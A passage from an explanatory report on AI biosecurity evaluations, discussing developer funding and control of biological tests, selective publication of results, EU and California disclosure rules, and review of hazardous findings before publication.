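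That evidence would probably have strengthened their doubts about practical uplift without removing the concern, because the trial could not rule out a moderate effect. The report's cautious position is easier to defend than a firm conclusion either way, but each government still has to decide how much restriction the remaining uncertainty justifies.

### Who runs the tests and who can check them

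Developers still run most biological tests of their own models, and they pay for or supply much of the rest. Up to two-thirds of the £300 million announced for the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab consists of credits and other help from two AI companies. The credits are valued at the prices the companies charge for using their models. A lab that relies on those models may find it hard to criticise or replace its suppliers. An industry body representing developers helped fund the Active Site trial. Scale AI, which built the American centre's chemistry benchmark, sells data and tests to AI developers.

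None of this proves that the results are biased. Developers' own tests led them to adopt costly safeguards in 2025, a result no company would want. Developers also have access that outsiders lack, such as to versions of a model without its safeguards and to records of how people use it, so the tests would be less informative if governments refused to work with them.

The more likely problem is selection, because a developer decides which tests to run, how much effort to put into them and what to publish. If it runs five small trials of a model that has no effect, and each has a 5 per cent chance of producing a false positive, there is about a 23 per cent chance that at least one will. The developer could then publish only the positive results to look cautious, or only the rest to avoid new safeguards. Active Site guarded against this by registering its main outcome in advance, and regulators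 could ask developers to do the same.

The EU code requires independent outside evaluators, but it allows exceptions if the company can't find qualified ones or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. California requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any.

#### Reviewing findings before publication

Publishing evidence that a model can help with a dangerous task could help an attacker, a problem that is rare in other fields. Many researchers therefore ask biosecurity specialists to review a study before publication and remove hazardous details. A published paper can't be recalled, and even a list of the tasks a model does well could show someone where to get help. Facts that are harmless alone may also become useful to an attacker when a study combines them.

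Readers who can't see the full version have to trust the people who did. Outsiders could spot Anthropic's impossible cut-off for Claude Opus 4 only because the company had published the numbers behind it. Similarly, Rodriguez and colleagues could show that bad advice had contributed to failures in the Active Site trial because they had access to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Without that access, many people would probably still think that poor manual skill explained most of the failures.

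A company can also cite danger to withhold a result when its real reason is that the result is commercially sensitive or embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell the difference. California's law limits this a little. A developer may remove information to protect public safety, security or trade secrets, but it must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the full version for five years. In the EU, the AI Office receives a much fuller report than the public does, so at least one outside body can check the reasoning.

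Researchers can also share sensitive material with selected people. The Microsoft team that tested DNA screening with modified sequences gave its data to a non-profit, which decides who may see it. Other specialists can then check the work, provided the non-profit doesn't turn away critics.

Much of the information outsiders need would not help anyone make a weapon. This includes the number of people in a trial, how researchers assigned them to groups, the success rate in each group and the margin of error. A reviewer can remove the biological details and keep all of this.
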